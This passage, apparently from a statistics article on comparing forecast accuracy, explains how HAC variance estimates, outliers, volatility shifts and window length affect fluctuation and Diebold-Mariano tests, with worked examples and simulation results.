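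A variance estimated within each window relies on few dates. With 30 independent normal loss differences, the ratio of the mean to its estimated standard error follows a t distribution with 29 degrees of freedom. It exceeds 3.012 in absolute value about 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.26% for a standard normal variable. For windows of ten dates in a sample of 100, the critical value is 3.393, and the chance that a single window exceeds it rises from 0.07% under the normal distribution to about 0.8%. These small differences add up because the test searches many windows, and estimating autocovariances from the same few dates makes the problem worse. Demetrescu, Hanck and Kruse (2021), in *Robust inference under time-varying volatility*, tried variance estimates that change over time and found that full-sample estimates typically did better in their simulations.

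### Why a reversal looks like serial correlation

Martins and Perron's main objection to the fluctuation test is that its HAC variance estimate can hide the changes the test is meant to find. If one forecast leads for a long stretch and then the other does, the loss differences are mostly above their average and then mostly below it. Neighbouring values are therefore similar even if the noise is independent, so the sample autocovariances are positive, and the HAC estimate adds them to the variance.

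The reversal example, with its leads of 0.8 and noise of variance 1, shows how much this matters. To set chance aside, put the noise at its expected contribution. The overall mean is zero, so subtracting it removes nothing, and the ordinary variance is $1 + 0.8^2 = 1.64$. The statistic for a window of 30 dates inside the first half falls from 4.38 to

$$\frac{4.38}{\sqrt{1.64}} = 3.42,$$

which is still above 3.012.

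Now include the autocovariances. There are $100 - j$ pairs of loss differences $j$ dates apart. In $j$ of these pairs the two dates lie on opposite sides of the change, so the product of their means is $-0.64$, and in the rest it is $+0.64$. The autocovariance is therefore

$$\gamma_j = 0.64 \times \frac{100 - 3j}{100},$$

or 0.62 at the first lag and 0.56 at the fourth. With Bartlett weights on four lags, the estimated long-run variance is

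$$1.64 + 2(0.8 \times 0.621 + 0.6 \times 0.602 + 0.4 \times 0.582 + 0.2 \times 0.563) = 4.05,$$

and the statistic is $4.38/\sqrt{4.05} = 2.18$. The test no longer rejects, although the true long-run variance is still 1.

A bigger reversal does not necessarily help, because it raises the denominator too. If each forecast leads by $\delta$ in its own half, the statistic is

$$\frac{\sqrt{30}\,\delta}{\sqrt{1 + c\,\delta^2}},$$

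where $c$ depends on the bandwidth and is 4.76 for $q = 5$. As $\delta$ grows, this approaches $\sqrt{30/c}$ and never exceeds it. The table gives the results for the three fixed bandwidths that Martins and Perron compared, with the ordinary variance in the top row.

| Bandwidth $q$ | Lags | Estimated variance, leads of 0.8 | Statistic, leads of 0.8 | Upper limit for larger leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
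| 1 | 0 | 1.64 | 3.42 | 5.48 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.87 | 2.59 | 3.21 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.05 | 2.18 | 2.51 |
| 9 | 8 | 6.25 | 1.75 | 1.91 |

With $q = 3$, the leads would have to be about 1.6 for the statistic to reach 3.012. With $q = 5$ or 9, the statistic cannot reach 3.012, however large the reversal at mid-sample.

The chance of rejecting can even fall as the reversal grows. When the leads are 0.8 and $q = 5$, a window inside the first half crosses the upper line only if the noise adds at least 1.68 standard deviations, which happens about 5% of the time. When the leads are 3, the noise must add at least 3.5 standard deviations, and the chance is 0.02%. The larger denominator shrinks the noise so much that it rarely lifts the statistic over the line, and the signal is too small to cross it alone. Martins and Perron also found in simulations that the test's power levelled off or declined as the change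 got bigger.

The bandwidth came from a standard method due to Andrews, which fits a simple autoregression and picks a longer bandwidth when the data look more persistent. A reversal makes the data look more persistent, so the method picks more lags. Even so, the bandwidth was not unusually long in the cases where power fell. It averaged between 4 and 6, close to the default of 5 that the statistical package Stata would use for 100 observations.

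Martins and Perron also correct an omission in the original formula by subtracting the overall mean before computing the autocovariances, which matters when one forecast has a constant lead. If forecast 2 led by 0.8 at all 100 dates and the analyst did not subtract the mean, the estimated variance with $q = 5$ would be about 4.15, and the constant lead would be as hard to detect as the reversal. Subtracting the mean solves that problem completely but does not help with a reversal whose average is already zero. The sup-Wald and UDmax tests measure the variance around separate means on each side of the estimated breaks, which in the example leaves little but the noise.

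### When few lags are enough

Whether a short bandwidth is justified depends on what the analyst can say about the forecasts before looking at the loss differences. A good one-step-ahead forecast has an unpredictable error. If the size of the error is also unpredictable, successive losses are uncorrelated under the null, and the ordinary variance is the right one to use. Adding lags then introduces estimation error and, if relative accuracy has changed, the inflation just described.

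Martins and Perron accept that someone with a strong prior belief of this kind may fix a short bandwidth. They still prefer to let the data choose it, because a short fixed bandwidth gives too many false alarms for a wide range of processes. One concern is that large shocks tend to follow large shocks in many economic and financial series, so squared errors can be correlated even when the errors themselves are not. In some of their simulations, the fluctuation test's power problem was milder with a fixed bandwidth of 5 than with Andrews's method, but the sup-Wald test and especially the UDmax test were still more powerful overall.

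Demetrescu and colleagues (2021) compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with simple alternatives for US output growth and inflation, and found correlations between successive loss differences ranging from −0.02 to 0.44. If the correlation fades geometrically, a value of 0.44 makes the statistic about 60% too large when its variance estimate includes no lags. At −0.02, leaving out the lags hardly matters.

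A sample correlation does not settle the question either. The reversal example has independent noise, yet its expected first-order correlation is $0.62/1.64 = 0.38$. An analyst who saw 0.38 in real data could not tell from that number alone whether the noise was persistent or the ranking had changed. Computing the correlation separately within stretches where relative accuracy looks stable would help. In the example, it would be close to zero in each half. This check is only rough, because the analyst has chosen the stretches after looking at the data.

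Using no lags is hard to defend for forecasts made several steps ahead, because even ideal forecasts made $h$ steps ahead have errors that overlap for up to $h - 1$ dates. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the analyst would want at least 11 lags. With Bartlett weights on 11 lags, the statistic in the reversal example could not exceed about 1.7, so the fluctuation test would be close to useless for detecting a reversal of this shape in a sample of 100 months.

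The R function *fluctuation_test*, which Krueger documents, uses the full-sample variance and zero lags by default, as Giacomini and Rossi did. The user can change the number of lags (the manual's example uses four) or turn off the full-sample estimate. Since four lags can lower a statistic from 3.42 to 2.18, a published result is hard to interpret without the number of lags. It would be sensible to report the test with and without lags, and to be cautious when the conclusions differ.

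### The average test suffers too

The Diebold-Mariano test divides by the same estimate, so a moving mean affects it as well. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, study equality on average, which holds in the reversal example. They prove that in large samples

$$\hat\sigma^2 \approx \sigma^2 + (1 + 2q\lambda)\,V,$$

where $V$ is the variance over time of the expected loss difference, and $\lambda$ is the area under the weighting function at positive lags (1/2 for Bartlett weights). In the example $V = 0.64$. With $q = 5$ the formula gives 4.84, somewhat more than the 4.05 computed above, because it is an approximation for long samples.

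A HAC estimator normally needs a bandwidth that grows with the sample, or it will omit correlation at longer lags. But if $V$ is positive, the estimate then grows without limit while the numerator of the statistic does not, so the test's size tends to zero. With the variance estimate fixed at its expected value, a nominal 5% test in the example rejects about 1.2% of the time using the ordinary variance and less than 0.01% of the time using four lags.

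The inflation that makes the test reject a true hypothesis too rarely also hides real differences. Suppose forecast 2 gets an extra 0.3 at every date of the reversal example, so that the expected loss differences are $+1.1$ and then $-0.5$, with an average of 0.3. The expected Diebold-Mariano statistic would be 3.0 with the true variance, but it is 1.49 with the variance estimated using four lags, so the difference is not significant. Harvey and colleagues show that the test still detects any fixed average difference in the long run, but it needs more data than usual. Detecting an average difference half as large normally takes four times as many dates, but it takes eight times as many with a moving mean and a bandwidth proportional to the cube root of the sample size.

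Their repair is to subtract a local mean from each loss difference instead of the overall mean. The local mean at date $t$ is a weighted average of nearby loss differences,

$$\hat m_t = \sum_{s=1}^{T} w_{t,s}\, d_s,$$

with weights that follow a bell curve centred on $t$ and add up to one. The analyst computes the autocovariances from $d_t - \hat m_t$ and leaves the numerator alone. With the settings they recommend, the bell curve has a standard deviation of about four dates in a sample of 100. In the reversal example the local mean would follow the step closely except near date 50, and what remained would be nearly all noise. They prove that the resulting estimate converges to the true long-run variance whether or not the mean moves, even if it jumps at a few dates. In simulations with 150 dates, uncorrelated noise of variance 1 and a smooth reversal from −0.5 to 0.5, the standard test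 rejected 0.1% of the time and the modified one 4.9%.

Subtracting a local mean makes the estimate too small when the noise is persistent, because such noise also produces stretches of high and low values, and the local mean removes part of them. With 75 dates and strongly correlated noise, the modified test rejected 8.8% of the time when the mean was constant, compared with 6.7% for the standard test. Harvey and colleagues also considered weights that turn negative at long lags, which can stop the estimate from growing with the bandwidth. The estimate would still be too large by $V$, so one would have to estimate $V$ and subtract it, and the version they tried rejected far too rarely in finite samples.

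In principle, the locally demeaned estimate would also work in the fluctuation test, because the theory behind the critical values requires only that $\hat\sigma$ converge to the true standard deviation. However, Harvey and colleagues recommend simulated critical values for small samples, and theirs are for the average test. Anyone using the new estimate in the fluctuation test would have to simulate new critical values.

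### One very large loss difference

A single extreme date creates a different problem. Suppose that one loss difference equals $D$ and is so large that all the others are negligible. The mean is $D/T$, so the numerator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic is

$$\sqrt{T}\,\bar d = \frac{D}{\sqrt T}.$$

The ordinary variance is

$$\hat\gamma_0 = \frac{D^2}{T} - \frac{D^2}{T^2} \approx \frac{D^2}{T},$$

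and its square root is about $|D|/\sqrt T$. The autocovariances contribute little, because each pair of dates includes at most one extreme value. The numerator and the denominator are therefore the same size, and the statistic is close to 1 or −1 regardless of how large $D$ is. It can never reach 1.96.

Iacone and colleagues prove this for a shock that grows faster than the square root of the sample size. If it grows more slowly, it has no effect on the test in large samples. If it grows at exactly that rate, it adds to both parts of the statistic, which then behaves like

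$$\frac{\sigma Z + \delta_1 + \delta_2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta_2^2}},$$

where $Z$ is standard normal, $\delta_1$ is $\sqrt T$ times the constant lead and $\delta_2 = D/\sqrt T$.

Oddly, this formula can make the test less favourable to a forecast because that forecast did much better on one date. Suppose forecast 2 leads by 0.3 at each of 100 dates, with noise of variance 1, which gives a statistic of 3.0 when $Z$ is zero. Adding 20 to one loss difference in favour of forecast 2 lowers the statistic to $(3 + 2)/\sqrt{5} = 2.24$. Adding 50 instead lowers it to 1.57, which is no longer significant.

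For the fluctuation test, a window that contains the extreme date has the statistic

$$\frac{|D|}{\hat\sigma\sqrt m} \approx \frac{|D|/\sqrt m}{|D|/\sqrt T} = \sqrt{\frac{T}{m}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt\mu}.$$

This is 1.83 for $\mu = 0.3$, well below the critical value of 3.012. For $\mu = 0.1$ it is 3.16, much closer to the critical value of 3.393 but still below it. All the windows without the shock have a statistic near zero, because they share the inflated denominator, so the test misses a real lead elsewhere in the sample as well as the shock. If the analyst estimated the variance separately in each window, the shock would not affect the windows that exclude it, but the window with the shock would have a statistic near 1, by the same argument as for the full sample.

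The result depends on the shock being very brief. Suppose three successive loss differences equal $D$, and the analyst uses a bandwidth of 3. The window sum is $3D$ and the estimated long-run variance is about $6.3D^2/T$, so the statistic is roughly $1.19/\sqrt\mu$. That is 3.77 for $\mu = 0.1$, which is above the critical value, and 2.18 for $\mu = 0.3$, which is below it. In simulations by Iacone and colleagues, the test likewise detected large three-date shocks with the shorter window but not with the longer one.

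They recommend leaving short periods of extreme instability out of the main comparison and examining them separately with methods that do not rely on an average. When the date of the shock is known in advance, a test by Andrews compares the squared deviation on that date with the squared deviations on ordinary dates. When the date is not known, the MAX procedure checks whether the largest squared loss difference in a monitoring period exceeds the largest one in an earlier training period. With 76 training dates and 4 monitoring dates, this would happen by chance $4/80 = 5\%$ of the time. However, the data that remain after leaving out a crisis show only which forecast is better in ordinary times, and a central bank may care most about the dates the analyst removed.

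### Changing volatility

The noise in the loss differences can also become larger or smaller while the two forecasts remain equally accurate. Suppose that economic shocks are twice as large in the last 30 of 100 dates. Squared errors are then four times as large, so the variance of the loss differences rises from 1 to 16. The full-sample variance is the average,

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 16 = 5.5,$$

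which is too low for the last 30 dates and too high for the first 70.

The statistic for a window covering the last 30 dates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{16/5.5} = 1.71$ instead of 1. It crosses the lines at ±3.012 about 7.7% of the time, so this window alone gives false alarms more often than the 5% meant for the whole test. In the quiet period the standard deviation is only 0.43. A lead of 0.8 there would give an expected statistic of 1.87 instead of 4.38, and the test would almost certainly miss it.

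The Diebold-Mariano test does not have this problem in large samples, because its numerator covers all 100 dates and so the average variance is the correct one to use. Demetrescu and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that this is no longer true if the analyst uses a long bandwidth with the adjusted critical values designed for it. They also show that large changes in volatility occur. For current-quarter output growth, the standard deviation of the loss differences between a no-change forecast and the Survey of Professional Forecasters fell from 28.7 in 1969–84 to 5.0 in 1985–2006.

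One correction is to standardise each loss difference by the volatility around its own date. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Tests for equal forecast accuracy under heteroskedasticity*, used a smoothed estimate of the changing variance to improve the power of the Diebold-Mariano test, and in 2026 Demetrescu and colleagues adapted the idea to rolling windows. The analyst smooths the squared loss differences over time to get a local standard deviation $\hat s_j$, and then runs the test on the ratios:

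$$\tilde F_t = \frac{1}{\tilde\sigma\sqrt m}\sum_{j=t-m/2}^{t+m/2-1}\frac{d_j}{\hat s_j}.$$

Here $\tilde\sigma$ is the long-run standard deviation of the ratios. In the example, taking ratios divides the last 30 loss differences by about 4, which puts all windows back on the same scale. Dividing by a changing number does not affect the fluctuation test's null hypothesis, because an expected loss difference of zero at every date remains zero. It would affect a hypothesis about the average across dates, because differences that cancel before the division may not cancel afterwards.

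The other correction is a wild bootstrap, which keeps the original statistic and replaces the critical value. In its simplest form, which takes the forecasts as given, it multiplies each loss difference by $+1$ or $-1$ at random, leaving it at its original date, and computes the fluctuation test's maximum on this artificial sample. It repeats this several thousand times and takes as the critical value the one that only 5% of the maxima exceed. The random signs make the expected loss difference zero at every date, as the null requires. Because the large values stay at their original dates, the artificial samples have the same noisy and quiet periods as the real one. Demetrescu and colleagues proved in 2021 that this gives the right rate of false alarms in large samples. If the aim is to compare the underlying models, the bootstrap also has to reproduce the errors in their estimated parameters.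 That requires knowing how the forecasters fitted their models, which outsiders often don't know.

The two corrections differ when a real lead occurs in a quiet period. The bootstrap raises the critical value but leaves the lead's statistic at 1.87, so the lead becomes even harder to detect. Local standardisation raises the statistic, but it needs enough data to estimate the local volatility, and in the 2026 simulations it still produced too many false alarms in samples of 50.

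Neither correction removes Martins and Perron's problem. In the reversal example, the squared loss differences average 1.64 in both halves, so local standardisation divides everything by the same number and the statistic with four lags is still 2.18. In the bootstrap, the random signs remove the apparent serial correlation from the artificial samples but not from the real one, so the critical value does not fall to match the reduced statistic. An analyst who expects both volatility and ranking to change would have to subtract a local mean before estimating either the local variance or the autocovariances.

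## Choosing the window length

The analyst has to choose the window length $m$ as well as the variance estimate. A long window averages a short episode together with the uneventful dates around it. A short window has a higher critical value and may contain too few dates for the normal approximation to work.

### Matching the window to the episode

Suppose forecast 2 leads by $\delta$ for $L$ consecutive dates, the forecasts are equally good otherwise, and the noise has a known variance of 1. The best-placed window has an expected statistic of

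$$\delta\sqrt m \ \text{ if } m \le L, \qquad \frac{\delta L}{\sqrt m} \ \text{ if } m \ge L,$$

which is largest when the window is exactly as long as the episode. A window half as long and one twice as long both lose 29% of that maximum.

The table shows this calculation for two earlier examples, each with 100 dates. Forecast 2 leads by 0.8 for 20 dates in one example and by 0.3 throughout in the other. The last row is the Diebold-Mariano test.

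| Window $m$ | 5% critical value | Expected statistic, 0.8 for 20 dates | Expected statistic, 0.3 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.393 | 2.53 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 3.179 | 3.58 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 3.012 | 2.92 | 1.64 |
| 50 | 2.779 | 2.26 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 1.60 | 3.00 |

The expected statistic exceeds the critical value for the short episode only at $m = 20$, and for the constant lead only when the window covers the whole sample, so no single length suits both.

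If the window is a fixed share of the sample, it grows with the length of the record, which makes short episodes harder to detect. With $\mu = 0.3$ and 400 dates, the window has 120 dates, and the same 20-date episode has an expected statistic of only 1.46.

The critical values also rely on the average over $m$ dates being close to normal far out in the tails. If the two forecasts have independent standard normal errors, a loss difference equal to half the difference between the squared errors has variance 1 but fatter tails than a normal variable. Demetrescu and colleagues used loss differences of this kind in two illustrations in 2026. The standardized average over ten dates then exceeds 3.393 in absolute value 0.25% of the time, 3.6 times as often as a normal variable would. For 30 dates and a critical value of 3.012, the factor is only about 1.5.

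Giacomini and Rossi found much the same trade-off in their simulations. According to Iacone and colleagues' summary, a window share of 0.1 distorts the test's size in finite samples, and larger shares have less power when relative accuracy is unstable. These results favour a share somewhat above 0.1, unless the analyst expects long episodes. Krueger's program defaults to 0.5, which is a long window for detecting temporary differences in accuracy.

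Some episodes are too short for any window share in the published table. Iacone and colleagues note that the Covid recession disturbed forecasts mostly for two or three quarters, but in a sample of 100 quarters even $\mu = 0.1$ gives a window of ten. They consider the fluctuation test better suited to economies that change slowly, or to spells of predictability that cover a sizeable fraction of the sample.

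### Trying several windows and reporting the best

The critical values do not account for running the test with several window lengths and reporting the one that rejects. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection would be $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%. Tests at the nine shares from 0.1 to 0.9 have data in common, so the chance is lower, but still above 5%. Even when a long window contains a short one, their statistics may not be closely correlated. For windows of 50 and 10 dates, the correlation is $\sqrt{10/50} = 0.45$.

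*Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) studies the same problem for the estimation window $R$. Published studies of exchange rates had used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months, and usually reported results for only one length. A reader cannot tell whether the researchers tried others first. Even a researcher who tried just one may have picked a length at which a real difference between the forecasts does not show up.

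Their solution is to compute the test for every $R$ between 15% and 85% of the sample, take either the largest value or the average, and compare it with a critical value derived for that summary. They recommend always using the same range, because otherwise a researcher could choose a range that gives a favourable result.

The largest-value version carries over to the evaluation window. The limit of the fluctuation test depends only on a Brownian motion $B$, so one can take the supremum over window shares as well as starting points,

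$$\sup_{\mu_{\min} \le \mu \le \mu_{\max}}\ \sup_{0 \le s \le 1-\mu} \frac{|B(s+\mu) - B(s)|}{\sqrt\mu},$$

and simulate its critical values from random walks. The single critical value would be higher than the one for any individual share in the range. An analyst who knows roughly how long an episode should last, say from the length of past recessions, will usually do better to fix one window before looking at the losses.

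### A window that shrinks as a share of the sample

For short episodes, Demetrescu and colleagues instead keep the fluctuation statistic but let the window grow more slowly than the sample, so that $m \to \infty$ while $m/T \to 0$. This changes the statistic's limiting distribution and therefore the critical value.

Write $M$ for the largest $|F_t|$ over all windows, and let $\ell = T/m - 1$, which is how far the window travels through the sample, measured in window lengths. The limit needs two constants that depend only on $\ell$:

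$$a = \sqrt{2\log\ell}, \qquad b = \sqrt{2\log\ell} + \frac{\log\log\ell - \log\pi}{2\sqrt{2\log\ell}}.$$

If the null is true, the rescaled maximum has the limit

$$P\{a(M - b) \le x\} \to \exp(-2e^{-x}),$$

which is a Gumbel distribution, one of the standard distributions for maxima. Setting the right-hand side to 0.95 gives $x = -\log(-\tfrac12\log 0.95) = 3.66$. The test therefore rejects at the 5% level when $a(M-b)$ exceeds 3.66, or equivalently when

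$$M > b + \frac{3.66}{a}.$$

No simulation is necessary.

The largest of many independent normal variables, suitably centred and scaled, approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. The statistics from separate blocks of dates are close to such variables. If 200 dates are cut into 22 blocks of 9, each block's statistic is roughly normal because it averages several dates, and the blocks are nearly independent because they do not overlap. As the sample grows, the blocks become longer and more numerous, so the normal and Gumbel approximations both improve. But if the window is a fixed share of the sample, the number of blocks does not grow.

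The overlapping windows between the blocks raise the maximum, and the constant $b$ has to allow for them. For a high threshold $u$, the expected number of separate times the path rises above $u$ is about $\ell u\,\phi(u)$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. These are rare and nearly independent, so the chance of having none is about $\exp\{-\ell u\,\phi(u)\}$. The limit has a factor of 2 because the path can also fall below $-u$. Setting $\ell u\,\phi(u) = e^{-x}$ and solving for large $\ell$ gives $u = b + x/a$, with the constants above. The sign of the fraction in $b$ matters in the limit, but with 200 dates and a window of 9 the fraction is only −0.006, so reversing its sign would barely move the threshold.

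For this case $\ell = 21.2$, $a = 2.47$ and $b = 2.47$, so the threshold for $M$ is about 3.95. That is higher than necessary if the noise is exactly normal and independent with a known variance. The statistic for a single window would then exceed 3.95 in absolute value 0.008% of the time, so with 192 windows the chance of a false rejection is at most 1.5%. But real losses are seldom normal, so the extra margin is useful. With the fat-tailed loss differences from the earlier example, a single window's statistic exceeds the threshold about ten times as often, and the upper bound rises to about 15%.

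The fixed-share limit is an unreliable approximation when the window is very short, and the Gumbel limit is unreliable when the window is long, because few blocks remain (only two at $m = T/2$).

The same threshold also works for monitoring forecasts in real time. An analyst who sets an end date in advance can compute the statistic for the newest window as each outcome arrives and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the statistic crosses the threshold. The variance estimate has to come from earlier data or from the first window, with updates along the way.

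### The rule of thumb and its cost in power

The theory requires $m$ to grow, but not too fast or too slowly, which leaves a wide choice in any actual sample. Demetrescu and colleagues suggest

$$m = \lfloor 0.3\,T^{0.65} \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For $T = 200$, $200^{0.65}$ is 31.3, and 0.3 times that is 9.4, so $m = 9$. They chose the rule because it performed well across their simulations, and it is not the solution to an optimisation problem. The exponent does fit the theory for local standardisation, which requires the window to grow a little more slowly than $T^{2/3}$.

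Short windows make a constant lead harder to detect. Demetrescu and colleagues prove that if forecast 2 leads by $K\sigma/(a\sqrt m)$ at every date, the chance of rejecting at the 5% level approaches

$$1 - \exp\{-0.0256\,(e^{K} + e^{-K})\}.$$

This is 5% at $K = 0$ and reaches 50% at $K = 3.30$. The table shows $K = 3.30$ as a lead, in standard deviations of uncorrelated noise, alongside the lead that the Diebold-Mariano test detects half the time.

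| Dates $T$ | Window $m$ | Threshold for $M$ | Lead detected half the time | Same, Diebold-Mariano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 3.88 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.92 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 9 | 3.95 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 14 | 4.01 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 41 | 4.14 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The shrinking-window test needs a lead about three times as large in ordinary samples, and the ratio gets worse as the sample grows.

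It is not the best test for every temporary lead either. In the example with a lead of 0.8 for 20 of 100 dates, the rule gives $m = 5$. A window inside the episode has an expected statistic of 1.79, far below the threshold of 3.92, so a fluctuation test with 20-date windows would do much better. The rule suits leads that are both short and large. If forecast 2 leads by 3 for five dates, the five-date window has an expected statistic of 6.7, while a 30-date window has 2.74 and would probably miss it. (These figures again use the true variance. Estimating it from the full sample would reduce both by about a sixth.)

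Lasting reversals are a worse case, because of the inflated variance estimate that Martins and Perron criticised. Suppose each forecast leads by $\delta$ in its own half of the sample. Even with no lags in the variance estimate, the statistic for a window inside one half is

$$\frac{\sqrt m\,\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}} < \sqrt m.$$

With $m = 9$ this is always below 3, so it cannot reach 3.95 however large the reversal, unless noise raises it. The same is true at $T = 400$, where the bound is $\sqrt{14} = 3.74$. Subtracting a local mean before estimating the variance should help here as well.

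With a short window, however, a single extreme date can be enough for a rejection. As shown earlier, the statistic for a window that contains one extreme loss difference approaches $\sqrt{T/m}$ as that difference grows. This limit is below the critical value when the window share is 0.1 or more. With 200 dates and a window of 9, the limit is 4.71, and a loss difference about 22 times the usual standard deviation would push the statistic past the critical value of 3.95. After a rejection, the analyst should check how many dates are responsible.

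### Why errors in the models' parameters matter less

Demetrescu and colleagues justify the short window mainly by pointing to estimation error. Their null hypothesis concerns the forecasts the models would make with their true parameter values. Correcting for estimated parameters requires details of the fitting that professional forecasters rarely disclose.

Parameters estimated from $R$ observations are typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt R$. Such an error can push the loss differences in a window the same way at every date. It then adds something proportional to $m/\sqrt R$ to the window's sum, and, after division by $\sqrt m$, something proportional to

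$$\sqrt{m/R}$$

to the test statistic. Suppose $R = T = 200$. For the Diebold-Mariano test, which averages all 200 dates, this factor is 1. For a fluctuation test with 60-date windows it is 0.55, and for a window of 9 dates it is 0.21. If $R$ grows in proportion to $T$ while $m/T$ shrinks, the factor goes to zero, and the Gumbel limit is the same as if the forecasters had known the true parameters. But 0.21 is not zero, so some distortion can remain in samples of realistic size.

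The formal condition is that the largest gap between an actual forecast and its ideal version, over all dates, shrinks faster than $1/(a\sqrt m)$. It does not matter how the gap arises, which is why the analyst need not know the method. Demetrescu and colleagues show that standard regression forecasts satisfy the condition if $m$ grows no faster than $T^\nu$, with

$$\nu < 1 - \frac{1}{2d},$$

where the predictors have $4d$ finite moments. For the exponent of 0.65 this means $d > 1.43$, or nearly six finite moments. Some financial series have tails too heavy for that. The forecast errors also need slightly more than four finite moments when the loss is the squared error.

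The assumption about $R$ is harder to verify. If a forecaster always fits the model to the latest 60 observations, the estimation error never shrinks, and the argument fails however long the evaluation sample is. It also fails when the two ideal forecasts are identical under the null, for example when one forecast is zero and the other uses a useless predictor. The ideal loss difference is then zero at every date, so there is no variance to divide by.

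Estimation error needs little correction in the common case where the forecasters fit their models by least squares and the analyst scores them by squared error. Its first-order effect cancels because least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with the predictors. The short window helps most with other methods, such as instrumental variables, or lasso and ridge regression, which both shrink the coefficients towards zero.

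### Scanning intervals of several lengths

A test can also search over the length of the episode and allow for that search in its critical value. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* uses such a test to check whether data on individual prices ever help to forecast British inflation. Its scan test covers every interval of 6 to 12 months in a 215-month record, for forecasts made 1 to 24 months ahead. The 1,449 intervals and 24 horizons give 34,776 combinations.

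The null hypothesis is one-sided: the candidate forecast is no better than its rival in any month at any horizon. A rejection therefore indicates which forecast was better, although the opposite test may reject too if each forecast had its own good periods. The loss is the absolute error. For an interval of $n_I$ months, let $S_I$ be the sum of the loss differences and $Q_I$ the sum of their squared deviations from the interval's own mean. The statistic is

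$$\frac{S_I}{n_I^{1/2-\gamma}\,Q_I^{\gamma}},$$

and the test uses its largest value over all intervals and horizons. At $\gamma = 1/2$ this is close to an ordinary t statistic with a separate variance for each interval. At $\gamma = 0$ it ignores the local variance. Intervals of 6 to 12 months are too short to estimate a variance well, and large values of $\gamma$ led to too many false rejections in simulations, so the study uses $\gamma = 0.1$.

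The scan therefore favours volatile periods. If all the losses in an interval become four times as large, the statistic grows by a factor of $4^{0.8}$, or about three, whereas a t statistic would not change. A modest but steady advantage in a quiet decade is unlikely to produce the maximum.

The critical value comes from a bootstrap that repeats the whole search on artificial data. Each round draws one random normal number per month. Within every interval, the program subtracts the interval's mean from the loss differences, multiplies each remainder by its month's random number, and recomputes the statistic. It then records the largest value over all 34,776 combinations. Apart from a small correction, the p-value is the share of 4,999 rounds in which this maximum exceeds the one from the real data. Because every interval and horizon uses the same monthly random numbers, the artificial statistics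 have roughly the same correlations as the real ones. The bootstrap therefore avoids counting thousands of overlapping intervals as independent tests. If a preliminary test finds serial correlation in the loss differences, the random numbers are correlated over time.

The proof that this works assumes that the expected loss difference varies little within each short interval relative to the noise. That is plausible for inflation, which is hard to forecast, but less plausible if the ranking of the two forecasts flips within a few months.

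In simulations built from the study's own loss differences, existing forecast-comparison tests rejected a true null hypothesis far too often, while the scan test was well calibrated. This setting is demanding for the fluctuation test because windows of 6 to 12 months out of 215 give a window share of 3% to 6%, below the smallest share in Giacomini and Rossi's table. The scan test also had an advantage, because simulations based on the same loss differences had guided the choice of $\gamma$.

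The microdata forecast applies gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method, to the monthly distribution of price changes in British shops. The two benchmarks are a standard seasonal model that uses only past inflation and the same machine-learning method applied to macroeconomic data. From 2015 to 2019, the seasonal model had a lower average error than the microdata forecast at all 24 horizons. From 2020 to 2024, the microdata forecast was better at 23 of them, by as much as 40% at long horizons. It did not predict the surge in inflation, but it predicted the decline of 2023–24 better than the seasonal model, which forecast that inflation would stay high.

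The study ran the scan and also a test of the average over the whole record.

| Comparison | p-value, scan of 6–12 months | p-value, whole record |
|---|---|---|
| Microdata against seasonal model | 0.041 | 0.152 |
| Microdata against macroeconomic data | 0.258 | 0.026 |
| Macroeconomic data against seasonal model | 0.037 | 0.024 |

In the first row, only the scan finds the advantage, as expected if the advantage was temporary. The second row shows the reverse, because the evidence accumulates over the whole record and no short interval stands out enough to remain significant after correcting for the search over 34,776 combinations.

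In the study, a forecast counts as better than a rival if either test rejects at the 5% level. As with trying several windows, using two tests raises the probability of a false rejection, here to as much as 10%. A simple correction is to double the smaller p-value in each row, which gives 0.082, 0.052 and 0.048, so only the macroeconomic forecast's advantage over the seasonal model remains significant. A looser standard is defensible because the tests only decide which forecasts enter a weighted combination. The weights then adjust to recent performance, so including a useless forecast would do limited harm.

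The evidence for microdata after 2020 is stronger in a comparison that involves no search. The study compared the combination of all three forecasts with a combination that left out the microdata, averaging over the 24 horizons in each of two fixed periods. The p-value was 0.548 for 2015–19 and 0.001 for 2020–24. But including the microdata reduced the average error after 2020 by only 2.9%. Whoever chose 2020 as the dividing line also already knew when inflation had surged, so the periods were not entirely independent of the outcome.

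## Simulation experiments on false alarms and missed differences

In a simulation, a researcher chooses a process that generates outcomes and forecasts, draws thousands of artificial samples from it, and counts how often each test rejects. The researcher knows whether the forecasts are equally good, and therefore whether each rejection is correct. With 2,500 samples, an estimated rejection rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so small differences between tests could easily be due to chance.

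When Giacomini and Rossi introduced their test, they simulated it using the ordinary sample variance with no lags. A window share of 0.1 gave too many false alarms, while longer windows missed more temporary differences. Later studies changed the variance estimate, the forecasting models and the length of the temporary difference, and some of their results look contradictory at first.

### False alarms from serial correlation

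The false-alarm rate of nearly 70% that Martins and Perron found came from loss differences with a correlation of 0.75 between neighbouring dates and a bandwidth fixed at 2. That bandwidth includes only half of the first autocovariance and none of the later ones, so the estimated long-run variance is 1.75 times the ordinary variance instead of 7 times. This makes every $F_t$ twice as large as it should be. For a single window and a critical value of 3.012, the doubling raises the chance of a false alarm from 0.26% to 13%, and searching over many windows raises it much further. When Martins and Perron chose the bandwidth by Andrews's method, the fluctuation test's false-alarm rate fell to between 5% and 10%.

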